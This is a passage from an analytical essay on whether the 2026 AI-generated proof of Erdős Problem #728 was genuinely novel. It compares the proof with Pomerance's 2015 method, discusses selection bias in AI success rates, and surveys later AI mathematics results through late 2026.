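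Ford and Konyagin's problem concerns n itself, whereas #728 concerns the numbers just above n. If a large prime p divides n + 1, the last digit of n in base p is large and doubling it produces a carry, but if p divides n, the last digit is 0 and doubling it produces no carry. Large primes therefore cause no trouble in #728, while Ford and Konyagin had to develop a way to handle them and used tools from Fourier analysis.

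Sothanaphan also discusses two recent papers, one co-written by Bloom in 2025, on numbers that produce few carries in several bases at once. Such numbers are rare, so they are harder to find than the typical numbers that #728 needs. But the papers show that specialists were working on closely related questions just before the AI proof, which makes it less likely that they had all overlooked a well-known solution.

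### Pomerance's reply and his note

Pomerance replied to the forum on January 11, five days after the second Lean proof. He said that a modification of his 2015 argument, using one lemma, should give a similar result. Sothanaphan points out that this lemma is identical to the AI proof's lemma about dividing by k!.

Pomerance then wrote up the extension in a short note, of which one version is dated January 27. The note contains two theorems, both valid for almost all m:

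- The product (m + 1)(m + 2)…(m + k) divides C(2m, m) for every k up to η log m, where η is any constant below 1/log 4, or about 0.721.
- C(m + k, k) divides C(2m, m) for every k up to exp(0.8√(log m)).

The first theorem strengthens the 1968 result and gives the best possible constant. The second includes the corrected #728 for every C. It has the same form as the general theorem that Sothanaphan first extracted from the AI proof, but is slightly stronger because it has 0.8 where his had an unspecified small constant. His later appendix matches Pomerance's constants.

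The speed of the reply suggests that the corrected problem was not difficult for Pomerance. Feng and colleagues similarly say that the open questions Aletheia answered in their own study, with the possible exception of Problem 1051, "could have been easily dispatched by the right expert".

The test is imperfect because Pomerance already knew that the result was true and that a computer had checked a proof of it. Sothanaphan does not say whether Pomerance found the lemma himself or saw it in the AI proof. Knowing which extension will work can save a mathematician weeks. But hindsight cannot have helped much here, because the estimates had been in print since 2015 and the missing lemma takes a paragraph to prove. Pomerance could probably have solved the problem earlier if someone had sent him the corrected statement.

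The AI solution was the first proof to address #728 explicitly. It does not count as an independent rediscovery, because the 2015 paper neither states the result nor implies it without a further argument. Pomerance's note supports the narrower criticism that the method was already available. Whether the added lemma is a new idea is a separate question.

### Barreto's own assessment

In the paper he co-wrote with Feng and colleagues, Barreto stresses that the AI solutions to #728 and three other problems "closely follow prior human arguments". According to the paper, the solutions to Problems 401, 728 and 729 appear to be inspired by Pomerance's work. The solution to Problem 205 resembles a heuristic argument that Wouter van Doorn had posted on Bloom's website.

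This assessment is somewhat more credible because Barreto would have gained from a more flattering one. The paper, which Google DeepMind led, is just as critical of the company's own system, Aletheia, and describes some of that system's new solutions as being at the level of student exercises. That makes it less likely that the paper played down what an OpenAI model had done.

The solutions to #728, #729 and #401, all linked to Pomerance, are also closely related to each other. AI systems solved #729 on January 10 and #401 on January 11, and people then noticed that modifications of the #728 argument were enough to solve both. Feng and colleagues list eight problems that AI had resolved autonomously by early February, but three of them rest on essentially one argument, so the list overstates the number of different proofs AI had found.

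### Three claims that fell

Other announcements from the same weeks show what happens when a search succeeds.

**Problem 333** concerns sets of whole numbers that make up a vanishing share of all whole numbers. Erdős and Graham asked in 1980 whether, for any such set A, there is a very sparse set B such that every number in A is the sum of two numbers in B. Sparse here means that the count of members of B up to N is eventually smaller than any fixed multiple of √N. A theorem that Erdős published with Donald Newman in 1977 directly answers this question. Aletheia had repeated their argument in early December and cited their paper in the last line of its answer. The team had not yet published its findings when Barreto announced his solution at Christmas. Barreto wrote on the forum that he had now "fallen for this twice", as Quanta Magazine reports.

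**Problem 397** asks whether there are only finitely many ways for two products of middle binomial coefficients to be equal, if all the coefficients are different. Both Aletheia and the combination of GPT-5.2 Pro and Aristotle found the same infinite family of examples. The first is

C(6, 3) × C(8, 4) × C(100, 50) = C(4, 2) × C(12, 6) × C(98, 49).

This can be checked by hand. The first two factors multiply to 1,400 on the left and 5,544 on the right, and C(100, 50) on the left is 3.96 times C(98, 49) on the right, so the two sides are equal. Someone later noticed that the problem was nearly identical to one from the 2012 selection test for China's International Mathematical Olympiad team, which a search of research journals would have missed. Feng and colleagues mention that a user of an olympiad forum had called the contest problem "too easy".

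Problem 281 was less clear-cut. Neel Somani obtained a proof from GPT-5.2 Pro later in January. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem*, Tao called it "perhaps the most unambiguous instance" of AI solving an open problem. KoishiChan then found that a theorem by C. A. Rogers reduces the question to a result that Harold Davenport and Erdős had proved in 1936. Rogers never published the theorem himself, but it appeared in a 1966 book by Heini Halberstam and Klaus Roth, and few later papers cite it. Tao described the AI proof as "rather different" from the earlier route.

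The result for #281 was therefore old, but the proof may have been new. For #728, nobody has found the result in earlier work, but the method is familiar. Feng and colleagues do not consistently separate the novelty of a result from the novelty of its proof. They name #281 among the AI results that turned out to be redundant, but keep it in their table of autonomous resolutions, with a footnote explaining that its proof is distinct.

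### From nine new solutions to four

Claims of novelty can quickly prove wrong. Google DeepMind's team at one stage believed that Aletheia had produced nine new solutions. Further literature searches and private consultation with outside experts reduced this to five, and the February 5, 2026 version of the paper has four. Feng and colleagues attribute every reduction to earlier literature, not to mathematical errors.

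The fifth solution that turned out not to be new was for part of Problem 935. After the team published its paper, van Doorn pointed out that the question was almost the same as one in Problem 367. Aletheia had used the same construction as a solution he had posted on the #367 page of Bloom's website on November 20, 2025.

The team found it harder to search the literature than to check the proofs. It suggests that duplication is so common because many of the solutions are too simple to have attracted attention if a person had found them. It also thinks it plausible that people had already found all the AI solutions that still seem new, but did not think them worth publishing or left them implicit in more general theorems. A search cannot settle this for #728 because it cannot find unpublished arguments, so in practice mathematicians have to judge novelty against what is on record.

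The fall from nine to four is a reason for caution about recent announcements, but #728 has survived more scrutiny than Aletheia's solutions had when the team first counted them. Quanta Magazine still reported no earlier solution in August 2026, seven months after the solution to #728 was announced.

### Reproducing a source without naming it

Finding no earlier solution does not show where GPT-5.2 Pro got its method. Language models can reproduce an argument from their training text without indicating its source. Feng and colleagues call this "subconscious plagiarism" and warn that formal verification cannot detect it.

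Their most suspicious case is Problem 1089, which the 1981 remark answers. The record of Aletheia's reasoning shows that it never opened the 1981 paper but repeatedly mentioned a sequel with very similar bibliographic details, by two of the same authors and a third. The team thinks Aletheia very likely drew on the 1981 paper from its training without saying so.

Problem 935 is evidence that a close resemblance can also arise independently. According to the record, Aletheia did not visit the page for #367, and van Doorn posted his comment after the model's training cutoff. Aletheia therefore cannot have copied his construction, but both may have drawn on older work, since parts of the construction are standard.

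The proof of #728 strongly resembles the one in the 2015 paper. Both separate the primes at 2k, treat the same two kinds of failure and add them up. The 2015 paper had been in print for a decade, so GPT-5.2 Pro may well have learned from it or from later work that used it. But Kummer's theorem leads naturally to counting carries, and a mathematician who had never read Pomerance could arrive at a similar plan. The word "inspired" in Feng and colleagues' paper is therefore a reasonable but unconfirmed guess about where the argument came from.

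Adamczewski and Bloom, drawing on Tao's 2026 lecture, describe the influence of earlier literature as a spectrum. At one end, a model reproduces a solution from its training data. Further along, it applies or recombines known techniques, which can be legitimate research. Problem 333 is near the first end because its answer was already in print. The January 6 proof of #728 is further along, because even a model that had memorized the 2015 paper would have had to let k grow, change the divisor and supply the lemma.

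Anyone who knowingly built on Pomerance's argument would be expected to cite it. Sothanaphan's paper cites it because people searched for related work after the proof was complete. A record of GPT-5.2 Pro's reasoning might show whether it used Pomerance's paper, but could not rule out an influence from training that the record doesn't show. OpenAI could check whether the paper was in the training data, though finding it there would not prove that the model had used it.

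## Deciding whether the proof contains a new idea

The January 6 proof adds one short lemma, about dividing by k!, to a method that Pomerance published in 2015. Whether this counts as a new idea depends on whether people mean a new theorem, a new proof, a new combination of known methods or a new method.

### Four meanings of "new"

The theorem is new as far as anyone knows. Nobody has found an earlier result covering every C, although the case of small C goes back to 1968. But new theorems are easy to produce. Multiplying two randomly chosen thousand-digit numbers almost certainly gives a fact that nobody has written down before.

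The first proof of a theorem is always a new proof, so this meaning of "new" is more useful when the result is old. For example, the AI proof for Problem 281 took a different route to a known result. For #728, the fair comparison is with Pomerance's proof of the nearest earlier theorem, and the two proofs follow almost the same plan.

The proof combines known methods in a way that nobody seems to have tried for this purpose. It joins Pomerance's treatment of the primes to a count, based on Legendre's formula, of what k! cancels. Both parts belong to the elementary theory of factorials and their prime factors, so the combination is modest.

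The proof introduces no new method. Kummer's theorem, the Chernoff bound and the union bound are all standard, and Pomerance had already used carries in much the same way. Tao made this point in the original announcement.

In the debate over #728, a "new idea" usually means a step that is not a routine use or combination of known methods. The only serious candidate is the lemma about k!, so the question is whether that lemma was routine.

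The form of the proof makes its novelty harder to judge. Sothanaphan wrote his paper partly because people wanted to know how complex and novel the argument was. This is difficult to tell from a Lean file, which has to include every step, even those a mathematician would skip. Tao describes a similar problem with polished AI prose. Human authors tend to leave traces of what they found difficult, such as an unusually careful lemma or an apologetic remark, which show readers where to slow down. Tao calls this "natural friction" and warns that AI editing can remove it, so that routine and difficult steps look equally easy.

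### Would an expert have found the step routine?

Pomerance's quick reply, which used an identical lemma, is fairly strong evidence that the step was routine for a specialist. Barreto's own assessment supports the same conclusion.

The mathematician W. T. Gowers has suggested a way to make such judgements depend less on impressions. He describes it in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*, by Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026), which combines a shortened version of OpenAI's counterexample with comments from nine mathematicians. Gowers and his research group measure a proof's difficulty by the shortest series of hints that would let experts reconstruct it. An expert without a hint of h bits can always try all 2^h possibilities instead, so Gowers proposes a score of roughly 2^h + t, where t is the time the expert needs once given the hints.

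Surprising hints have to count for more. "Look for a counterexample" takes only one bit to convey, but it would have been very valuable to people working on the unit distance conjecture, because most of them believed the conjecture was true.

Gowers does not apply the measure to #728, but a rough attempt is possible. For someone who knew the 2015 paper, the hint "try C(m + k, k) instead of n + k" would probably have been enough. Even being told that the answer is yes would not have been very surprising, since Erdős and his co-authors already suspected that small primes alone caused the logarithmic limit.

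The test for a new idea can be too strict. Melanie Matchett Wood, one of the nine commentators, believes that the same group of experts would have found the unit distance counterexample if they had spent as much time looking for it as they spent studying the AI solution. She adds that nobody had a reason to assemble such a group. If a proof contains no new idea whenever the right experts could have found it, then one of the most celebrated AI results of the year contains no new idea. Jacob Tsimerman, another commentator, warns that it is "always tempting to look at a completed proof and declare it obvious".

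Failed attempts are better evidence than guesses about what experts could have done. Tsimerman had briefly tried to build a counterexample to the unit distance conjecture and made no progress. Lichtman had tried to prove the conjecture in Problem 1196 and got stuck. No one is known to have tried the corrected #728 and failed, so there is no failed attempt to weigh against Pomerance's quick reply.

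### Did the proof surprise specialists?

What surprised people about #728 was mainly that AI systems had proved it, since the method was already familiar.

By contrast, Castelvecchi reports that the strategy for Problem 1196 surprised specialists, and that Lichtman compared it to a chess opening that people had overlooked because of "human aesthetics and convention". Tao told Scientific American that the people who had worked on the problem "collectively made a slight wrong turn at move one".

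Surprise is an unreliable measure of novelty because it depends on what people expected and how much they have been told. When Gowers first heard about the unit distance result, he thought AI had proved the conjecture, and he spent the evening adjusting his view of the world. The next morning he was relieved to learn that AI had found a counterexample, since he could imagine a computer doing that by trying many things and getting lucky. Bloom's surprise also faded somewhat when he heard that it was a counterexample, and again when he saw that it generalised Erdős's own construction. A specialist's reaction after reading the proof is therefore better evidence than a reaction to the announcement.

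### Does the argument work elsewhere?

Modifications of the #728 argument also solve Problems 729 and 401, which AI systems settled within days of #728. Problem 729 drops the helping factor and instead ignores primes below some fixed limit. In effect, it asks whether a + b can exceed n by any chosen multiple of log n while a!b! divides n! apart from those primes. Problem 401 is a more precise version that also limits how far the powers of the small primes in a!b! may exceed those in n!.

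To cover all three, Sothanaphan extracted a general theorem. For each prime p, let the surplus be the power of p in C(2m, m) minus the power of p in C(m + k, k). The theorem states that there are positive constants c₁ and c₂ such that, for almost all m, every k up to exp(c₁√(log m)) and every prime p,

- the surplus is at least c₂ log m / log p if p ≤ 2k;
- the surplus is at least 0 if p > 2k.

Since m has about log m / log p digits in base p, the surplus of carries for the smaller primes is at least a fixed fraction of the number of digits. This surplus comes from slack in the original proof. In the earlier example, where log M is 10,000, more than 3,000 carries are left over in base 2.

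| Problem | What the surplus has to cover | Why it is large enough |
|---|---|---|
| #728 | Nothing; it only has to be at least 0 | Immediate from the theorem |
| #729 | The factors of p in k!, for every prime p above a fixed limit | k! has few factors of a large prime |
| #401 | The same, and each small prime may fall short by at most 2m | The shortfall is only of order log m |

The step for #729 is short. With the same substitution as before, n = 2m, b = m and a = m + k, we have

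n! / (a!b!) = C(2m, m) / (C(m + k, k) × k!).

The surplus therefore has to cover the factors of p in k!, and there are at most k/(p − 1) of these. If k is C log m, it is enough that c₂/log p is at least C/(p − 1), which is true for every sufficiently large p. With the sharper constants in Sothanaphan's appendix, c₂ can be any number below ½, and the condition becomes

(p − 1) / (2 log p) > C.

For C = 1, this holds for every prime from 5 upwards, so only 2 and 3 can cause problems. For C = 5, it holds for every prime from 41 upwards.

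Pomerance's 2015 estimate guarantees about D/(5 log D) carries when a number has D digits. That is enough for #728 but too few for #729, which needs a fixed fraction of D. The AI proof gets that many carries from the Chernoff bound. This is a better choice of method than the 2015 paper's, but it is not a new idea, because the Chernoff bound is a standard tool.

The proof of #728 does reasonably well on this test, since one argument solved three listed problems. But all three concern nearly the same quotient of factorials, and the argument barely changes between them. Solving a problem that had not looked related would be stronger evidence of a new idea.

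### Does the proof explain anything?

When Bloom assesses an AI-generated proof, he asks whether it has "taught us something new about the problem". He gave a qualified yes for the unit distance counterexample, because it showed that number theory has more to contribute to such questions than people had suspected, but introduced no powerful new geometric tools.

The argument for #728 helps explain why the limit exists and what it takes to get past it, but Erdős and his co-authors had already guessed this explanation. The solution of #729 quite directly confirms their suspicion about the small primes by showing that, for any multiple of log n, only a fixed finite set of them stands in the way. The solution of #728 then shows that the factorial of the excess supplies enough of those primes to remove the obstacle.

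Tao argues that even after a proof is correct and readable, other mathematicians have to digest the result, and that it should eventually reach textbooks in its natural generality, with "its right proof rather than its first proof". The early stages of this process went quickly for #728. By the end of January, Sothanaphan had found a general theorem and Pomerance had placed the result within his own earlier work. It probably helped that so much of the argument was familiar.

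### Is a combination of known methods enough?

In January 2026, Tao saw a trade-off between how much AI had done and how difficult or novel the solution was, and #728 fits it well. In many of the most autonomous cases, people had found a very similar result in the literature, proved by a similar method.

Feng and colleagues write that many of the AI solutions that attracted attention on social media "proved to be derivative upon closer inspection". In May, Castelvecchi described AI systems as "still mostly rehashing techniques" from the existing literature, but made an exception for cases like Problem 1196.

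Adamczewski and Bloom give the best reply. They point out that solutions to open problems often synthesise existing ideas, even if the final arrangement is new. A famously difficult problem may be solved by "a small tweak of existing methods" that everyone had missed. They conclude that experts may need time to tell a significant new idea from a repackaging of earlier work. They also accept that recombining known techniques can be legitimate research, at the far end of the spectrum they drew from Tao's lecture.

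This argument does not give AI special treatment. Bloom is willing to call AI solutions unoriginal, and the same paper describes many of those to Erdős problems as "straightforward modifications of well-known techniques". Human mathematicians have also produced celebrated results with short proofs. In the collection by Alon and colleagues, Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto cites Zeev Dvir's proof of the finite field Kakeya conjecture and Hao Huang's proof of the sensitivity conjecture. Litt suggests that such problems can remain unsolved because specialists have settled on the wrong approach, or because the solution needs ideas from an area they do not know.

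A combination of known methods can contain a new idea, and much admired human work consists of such combinations. A more useful standard is how closely related the methods were and how hard it was to see that they could be combined. For #728 they were closely related, and the main thing left to notice was the effect of dividing by k!.

Building a new theory is a different kind of achievement. *AI-led solutions of Erdős problems spark debate over the future of mathematics* (Physics World, 2026) quotes François Charton, an AI engineer at the start-up AxiomMath, as saying in May that AI could find surprising relations but that theory building was "completely out of reach right now". Whether or not he was right, the proof of #728 is not evidence against his claim, because it introduces no new mathematical objects or framework.

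### Problem 1051: no obvious human model

Problem 1051 is whether the sums of certain infinite series of fractions are always irrational. Aletheia solved it during its December 2025 run. Feng and colleagues say it is not obvious to them that any earlier human argument directly inspired the solution, although people had already published work on closely related problems.

Even so, the central idea is classical. Aletheia applied a known test for irrationality, Mahler's criterion, to the tail of the series, meaning all the terms after a certain point. Roughly, if the whole sum were an ordinary fraction, the tail could not be too small compared with the denominators of the terms before it.

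The solution therefore does better than #728 only in that nobody has identified a paper whose plan it follows. That could still change, as it did for several of Aletheia's other solutions. Feng and colleagues called the problem "slightly non-trivial" and did not think the solution was enough for a research paper by itself, though people and AI systems later generalised it into one.

### Problem 1196: a different first move

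Problem 1196 is about primitive sets, in which no number divides another. In 1966, Erdős and two co-authors conjectured that if every member of such a set is at least x, the sum of 1/(a log a) over all members a is at most 1 plus an error that tends to zero as x grows. Lichtman had proved the best earlier bound, about 1.399.

GPT-5.4 Pro's output led to the method that *Primitive sets and von Mangoldt chains* (Alexeev, Barreto and colleagues, 2026) describes. The method repeatedly divides a number by a randomly chosen power of a prime. If the current number is n, it chooses each power of a prime p that divides n with probability log p / log n. From 12, for example, it divides by 2 or by 4 with probability 0.279 each, and by 3 with probability 0.442. These probabilities add up to 1 because log 2 + log 2 + log 3 = log 12.

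Each number in such a chain divides the one before it, so a primitive set can contain at most one of them. Suppose we can choose a random chain that contains each number a ≥ x with probability at least 1/(a log a), up to a small relative error. The probabilities for the members of a primitive set add up to at most 1, because no chain contains two of them. This gives the conjectured bound.

The ingredients were again familiar. The identity that makes the probabilities add up to 1 is a basic fact of number theory, and Scientific American reports that the formula was well known in related areas, but nobody had thought to use it here. Alexeev and colleagues explain that, in hindsight, much of the earlier work can be seen as using a chain that always divides by the largest prime factor. For the wider class of sets suited to that chain, the corresponding bound is false by a factor of about 1.78,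 which helps explain why people had to abandon the chain.

The method has also worked on other problems. Alexeev and colleagues use it to prove another 1966 conjecture, Problem 1217, about long chains of numbers in which each divides the next. They also give a shorter proof of Problem 164, which Lichtman had solved in 2022, and prove a revised form of the Banks–Martin conjecture, which specialists had long seen as a unifying theorem for the subject. One known sharp bound for primitive sets did not follow from the method. Still, it has been reused much more widely than the #728 proof, and it was found after specialists had tried the original problem and failed.

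### The unit distance counterexample: tools from another field

Erdős conjectured that among n points in the plane, the number of pairs exactly one unit apart is never much larger than n. More precisely, for any fixed ε above 0, it should be below n^(1 + ε) once n is large enough. OpenAI's internal model constructed sets of points that exceed this bound. The improvement is tiny (ε is about 6 × 10⁻³⁸ in one explicit version by Alon and colleagues), but any positive value refutes the conjecture.

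Erdős's best examples were square grids. A point (x, y) with whole-number coordinates can be treated as the complex number x + iy, so we can use number theory. A natural way to try to improve on the grid is to use numbers from a more complicated system, called a number field, and then take more and more points. Will Sawin, one of the commentators, explains that this looks unpromising because every fixed field of the suitable type gives the same bound Erdős already had.

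The model instead kept the size limit on the points fixed and used a sequence of fields of increasing degree (roughly, increasing complexity). It needed fields that stay well behaved as the degree grows, and took them from a theory that Golod and Shafarevich had developed for other purposes. Alon and colleagues trace several crucial ideas to earlier papers, but call letting the degree grow a novel ingredient. Arul Shankar, a number theorist at the University of Toronto, went further and credited current models with "original ingenious ideas".

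According to Bloom, a human mathematician would have needed to do several things to find the construction: spend serious time on the problem, try to disprove a conjecture that Erdős firmly believed, think it worth exploring other number fields, and know enough class field theory to recognise that the necessary fields exist. For #728, knowing Pomerance's paper and seeing the corrected question would probably have been enough.

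The unit distance result also has better evidence of how the model reached its idea. Shankar read its chain of thought, the working text that a model produces before its answer, and found that the model spent most of its effort on constructing a counterexample, moved quickly through a wide range of approaches, and became methodical once it reached the crucial one. There is no comparable public record for #728.

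## Judging how much the result mattered

People who called the result a milestone in January 2026 mixed three claims: that the theorem was important, that AI had never done such a thing before, and that more such results would follow. A proof that used familiar methods could still support the last two.

### The theorem itself

There is little evidence that the theorem is important. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, a survey by the Stanford mathematician Liu (2026), calls #728 "open but minor". Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology said in Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?*, published in February, that most Erdős problems are individual questions whose solutions may have no wider implications. Mathematicians rarely bother to send journals their solutions to the obscure ones.

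The argument for #728 also settled two closely related problems, but the unit distance counterexample had a much wider effect. Quanta Magazine reports that four mathematicians, including Bloom, soon used related techniques to disprove a version of Erdős's sum-product conjecture. The conjecture is roughly that a set of numbers cannot have both few distinct sums and few distinct products.

Litt told Castelvecchi in May that the solution of Problem 1196 was "reasonably interesting", unlike the AI solutions to Erdős problems in the months before it, a group that includes January's solution of Problem 728. The problem's age doesn't show that the result mattered either. The difficulty of Erdős problems varies by "several orders of magnitude", and many of the easier ones have never had serious attention, according to Tao's wiki, as reported by The Decoder.

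### What kind of first it was

Computers had solved open problems without human help long before 2026. In 1996 a program called EQP proved that every Robbins algebra is Boolean, settling an algebra question from the 1930s. Liu regards this as brute force because the program searched through symbolic manipulations faster than a person could, without generating ideas. So #728 can only be claimed as a first for language models.

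Earlier claims that language models had solved Erdős problems each failed on one point. The ten solutions that GPT-5 found in 2025 were already in print, and so was the answer to Problem 333. Aristotle's proof of Problem 124 answered a flawed version of the question. Problem #728 was the first announced case in which AI supplied the mathematics, the proof answered the intended problem, and nobody could find the result in earlier work, which makes it a real but narrow milestone.

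The word "announced" is needed because Aletheia probably solved Problem 1051 about a month before #728 was solved, but the result was announced several weeks after #728. Feng and colleagues ran Aletheia on the 700 open problems from December 2 to 9, 2025, and that run produced the solution to #1051, which they still class as an autonomous resolution. They then spent weeks checking the answers and searching the literature, and published at the end of January. Mathematicians usually give priority to whoever publishes first, and the team accepted this for Problem 397, which others had also solved in the meantime. The December date is a better guide to when AI became able to do such work.

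### The "historic moment"

The most enthusiastic phrase of that month, "historic moment", comes from the headline of the Rényi Institute's January 23 notice. The notice summarizes a Hungarian article, and nobody in it uses the phrase, so it should not be credited to Dániel Varga, who spoke only of hope for breakthroughs in physics, materials science, biology and medicine.

The notice relied on Tao's database as it stood two days earlier. It credits OpenAI's models with complete solutions to Problems 205 and 652, for which nobody had found even a partial solution in the literature, and to three others that it does not name. #728 may be one of those three, but it could not have been grouped with 205 and 652, because people had already found similar results.

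Even the first group soon looked weaker, because Feng and colleagues pointed out that #652 follows immediately from published results and that the solution to #205 resembles the heuristic argument van Doorn had posted.

The case for a historic moment is stronger for the whole run of results than for #728 alone. An undergraduate and a friend with no mathematics degree were getting correct proofs of research questions, several in a month, from a model that anyone could subscribe to. Sébastien Bubeck, a mathematician at OpenAI, recalled in Castelvecchi's article that a year earlier people had suspected that something fundamental would always keep language models from going beyond their training data. One clear counterexample would be enough to refute that. #728 did show that a model could reach a theorem nobody had published, though its method was too close to Pomerance's to make it an ideal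 counterexample.

In March, János Pach of the Rényi Institute called the pace of progress "staggering" but said that Erdős's most important problems were still unsolved, according to the institute's summary of the interview. In July he told the institute that "the breakthrough" had come later, on May 20, when OpenAI announced the unit distance counterexample.

### Speed and difficulty

The Decoder's headline presented Tao as warning that the win "says more about speed than difficulty". This mainly meant the speed of writing and rewriting a proof. But Tao also made an argument about difficulty that involves a different kind of speed.

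Tao attributed the trade-off between AI involvement and difficulty partly to selection. A person can run an autonomous system on hundreds of problems at little cost. Such a sweep will mostly solve obscure problems with straightforward solutions, because those are the ones within reach that nobody has bothered to solve. He estimated that the tools available in January could solve one or two percent of the open Erdős problems with minimal human help.

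This fits the view of Feng and colleagues that the questions in their study had stayed open "through obscurity rather than difficulty" and that the right expert could easily have answered them. But experts have limited time, and somebody has to bring each question to the right expert. Pomerance was the right expert for #728, and nobody is known to have asked him about it before AI solved it. The systems gave the problem attention that specialists had not, which is useful even when the mathematics is easy.

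Whether this saves time overall is less clear. Feng and colleagues object that people who say AI is "accelerating science" tend to count only the cases where it beat a human to an answer, and leave out the hours spent checking wrong answers, tracking down subtle errors and looking for earlier solutions. In their study, 137 of the 200 answers that mathematicians graded were fundamentally flawed.

### Success rates and selection bias

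The success rate of one to two percent on Erdős problems comes from a database that Paata Ivanisvili and Mehmet Mars Seven set up to record both failures and successes. Tao recommended it on January 17, eleven days after the second proof of #728, because people have little incentive to report failures and news of failures is less likely to spread.

With more than 600 problems open, that rate would give roughly 6 to 12 solutions. Tao called the resulting set of contributions impressively large, but said they were overwhelmingly at the easy end and not yet a sign that the median Erdős problem was within reach.

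On *Problem Hunting with LLMs*, the database's website, "solved" means only that a model produced a claimed solution. Reviewers then add a label, such as "technicality" for an answer that does not address the intended problem, "known" for one that reproduces an existing result, or "accepted" for one that somebody has verified. Most of the early attempts used GPT-5.2 Pro, the model used on #728.

The Google DeepMind study gives the fullest picture of what a list of successes leaves out.

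| Stage of the Aletheia study | Number | Share of 700 |
|---|---|---|
| Problems attempted | 700 | 100% |
| Answers Aletheia marked as potentially correct | 212 | 30% |
| Answers that mathematicians judged technically correct | 63 | 9% |
| Answers that also addressed the intended problem | 13 | 1.9% |
| Apparently new solutions, first version of the paper | 5 | 0.7% |
| Apparently new solutions, after a further literature find | 4 | 0.6% |

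If the team had published only the last row, readers would have seen four successes and no failures.

Even the 13 in 700 is not the rate at which Aletheia proves open problems, as *From Solvers to Research* explains. The 13 include answers that Aletheia found in the literature, and the 700 include problems that were open only according to the website. The true rate could also be somewhat higher than the table suggests, because mathematicians did not grade the 488 answers that Aletheia's own check rejected.

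The success rate is much higher when counted from published papers. *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (2026), a survey of papers that made substantial use of AI, found 717 records of named open problems and labelled 510 (71%) as fully resolved. Newer models explain some of the gap, but people also mostly write papers about problems on which they made progress.

Unreported failures make it much harder to judge how capable an AI system is. Suppose one system solves 1% of the problems it tries and another solves 10%, and each makes 100 independent attempts on different problems. The weaker system has a 63% chance of solving at least one, and the stronger system is almost certain to, so hearing only that a system has solved something barely helps us tell which of the two it is. Hearing that it solved exactly one out of 100 helps far more, because the weaker system is about 1,250 times as likely as the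 stronger one to get that result.

Because Barreto and Price did not publish their failures, the news about #728 was poor evidence of how often GPT-5.2 Pro and Aristotle would solve a problem like this one. It was still good evidence that they could, since a single verified proof is enough for that.

### From nine problems in May to the Riemann hypothesis

In May a different Google DeepMind team reported both how many problems its system tried and how many it solved. The system, described in *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues, 2026), writes and revises Lean proofs until the computer accepts one. The team ran it on all 353 Erdős problems that then had a formal statement in a public collection. It solved nine, or 2.5%, for a few hundred dollars per problem.

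The nine include separate parts of the same problem, so they cover only seven of Bloom's numbered problems. Two of the nine are variants of the listed question, one of which Erdős never posed. If each of the 353 attempts had cost $300, the cost per success, including failures, would have been nearly $12,000.

Some of these problems were better tests of difficulty than #728. Two parts of Problem 12 date from 1970, and several earlier papers had addressed the first. That part is to find an infinite set of whole numbers that is fairly dense even though no member divides the sum of two larger members. The system built such a set from widely separated blocks.

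Problem 125 had a history more like that of #728. It concerns sums of two numbers, one whose base-3 digits are all 0 or 1 and one whose base-4 digits are all 0 or 1. Erdős asked whether these sums have positive density but did not specify which kind of density. After the system solved one reading, the wording was corrected to "lower density", and the system then proved that the lower density is zero.

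Tsoukalas and colleagues also tried a much simpler design that alternates between a general-purpose language model and Lean. This automated a process similar to what Barreto had done by hand in January. It solved all nine problems too, though the harder ones cost more. But the team tested it only on problems that the full system had already solved, so its success rate on the whole set is unknown.

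The best-known results came later, mostly from unreleased or newer models. The unit distance counterexample came in May, and in July Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, found with Claude Fable 5. A polynomial map can be reversed near every point if a certain determinant of its derivatives is a nonzero constant. The conjecture was that another polynomial map then reverses it everywhere. The counterexample is an explicit map in three dimensions that sends different points to the same place. Liu notes that another group verified it by computer within a day, but that experts care mostly about the two-dimensional case, which remained open.

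In October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts, which Liu groups into 372 families of results. They came from about 4,000 attempted problems, or roughly one family for every eleven attempts. That is several times January's success rate, but the problems were different and about half of the manuscripts were unverified at release. Within days OpenAI had withdrawn three manuscripts and revised fourteen.

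On November 20 Alpöge, working with Claude, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how regularly the primes are spread out. The proof takes about 17 million lines of Lean code, according to Torres's *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (2026). A day later the Lean and Mathlib communities confirmed that the code proves Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis. They expressed "full confidence" in the proof in an announcement quoted in Slashdot's *The New 'Riemann Hypothesis' Proof Has Been Confirmed in Mathlib/Lean Communities* (2026). Sutherland, who had seen little wider significance in Erdős problems, called this result "an historic moment".

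The Riemann hypothesis is far more important than #728, but the #728 result does better on two of the earlier tests. Alpöge guided Claude through months of repeated work, whereas Barreto is known to have made only one follow-up request between the two proofs of #728. People could read an account of the #728 proof within days, while Alpöge said that written versions of the new Riemann hypothesis proof ran to more than 250,000 pages.

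### Which predictions held

Tao's two main judgements from January have held up well. He called #728 a sign of a genuine increase in what AI could do, and the rest of the year confirmed it. His caution about whether AI could solve the median Erdős problem also held for some time. Bloom's website listed 483 solved problems in late January and 565 in August, when 652 were still open. By the end of October, AI systems or people had solved 17 of the 68 hard problems in Adamczewski and Bloom's benchmark, and the same caution would have been much harder to defend, though Tao had written only that the median problem was "not yet" within reach.

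Other cautious statements became outdated sooner. Scientific American wrote in February that AI was "still nowhere near being able to solve major open problems in math". In mid-April Quanta Magazine wrote that no single new result was "a world-beating breakthrough". Both may have accurately described what AI had done by then, but they were poor guides to the next few months, since the unit distance counterexample appeared in May.

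The year's proofs do not test Varga's hopes for physics and medicine. Lean can confirm a proof within hours or days, but a new drug or material has to work in experiments. Success at mathematics shows only that AI might help suggest candidates.

On its own, #728 gave little reason to expect what followed. In January, at least two futures were plausible. AI might have gone on answering obscure questions with standard methods, or it might soon have solved famous ones. #728 was about equally likely to happen in either case. The speed of change was better evidence for the second. In July 2025, OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's models were solving contest problems for school students, and six months later people were using models to prove small new theorems.

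Later success also cannot make the proof of #728 more novel, because novelty depends on what mathematicians already knew on January 6, 2026, and that included Pomerance's method. There is no sign that the later breakthroughs built on the proof. The unit distance counterexample, for example, used algebraic number theory unrelated to counting carries. Liu's history of the year places #728 among the "low-hanging Erdős problems", and its list of "publishable and important results" begins in May.
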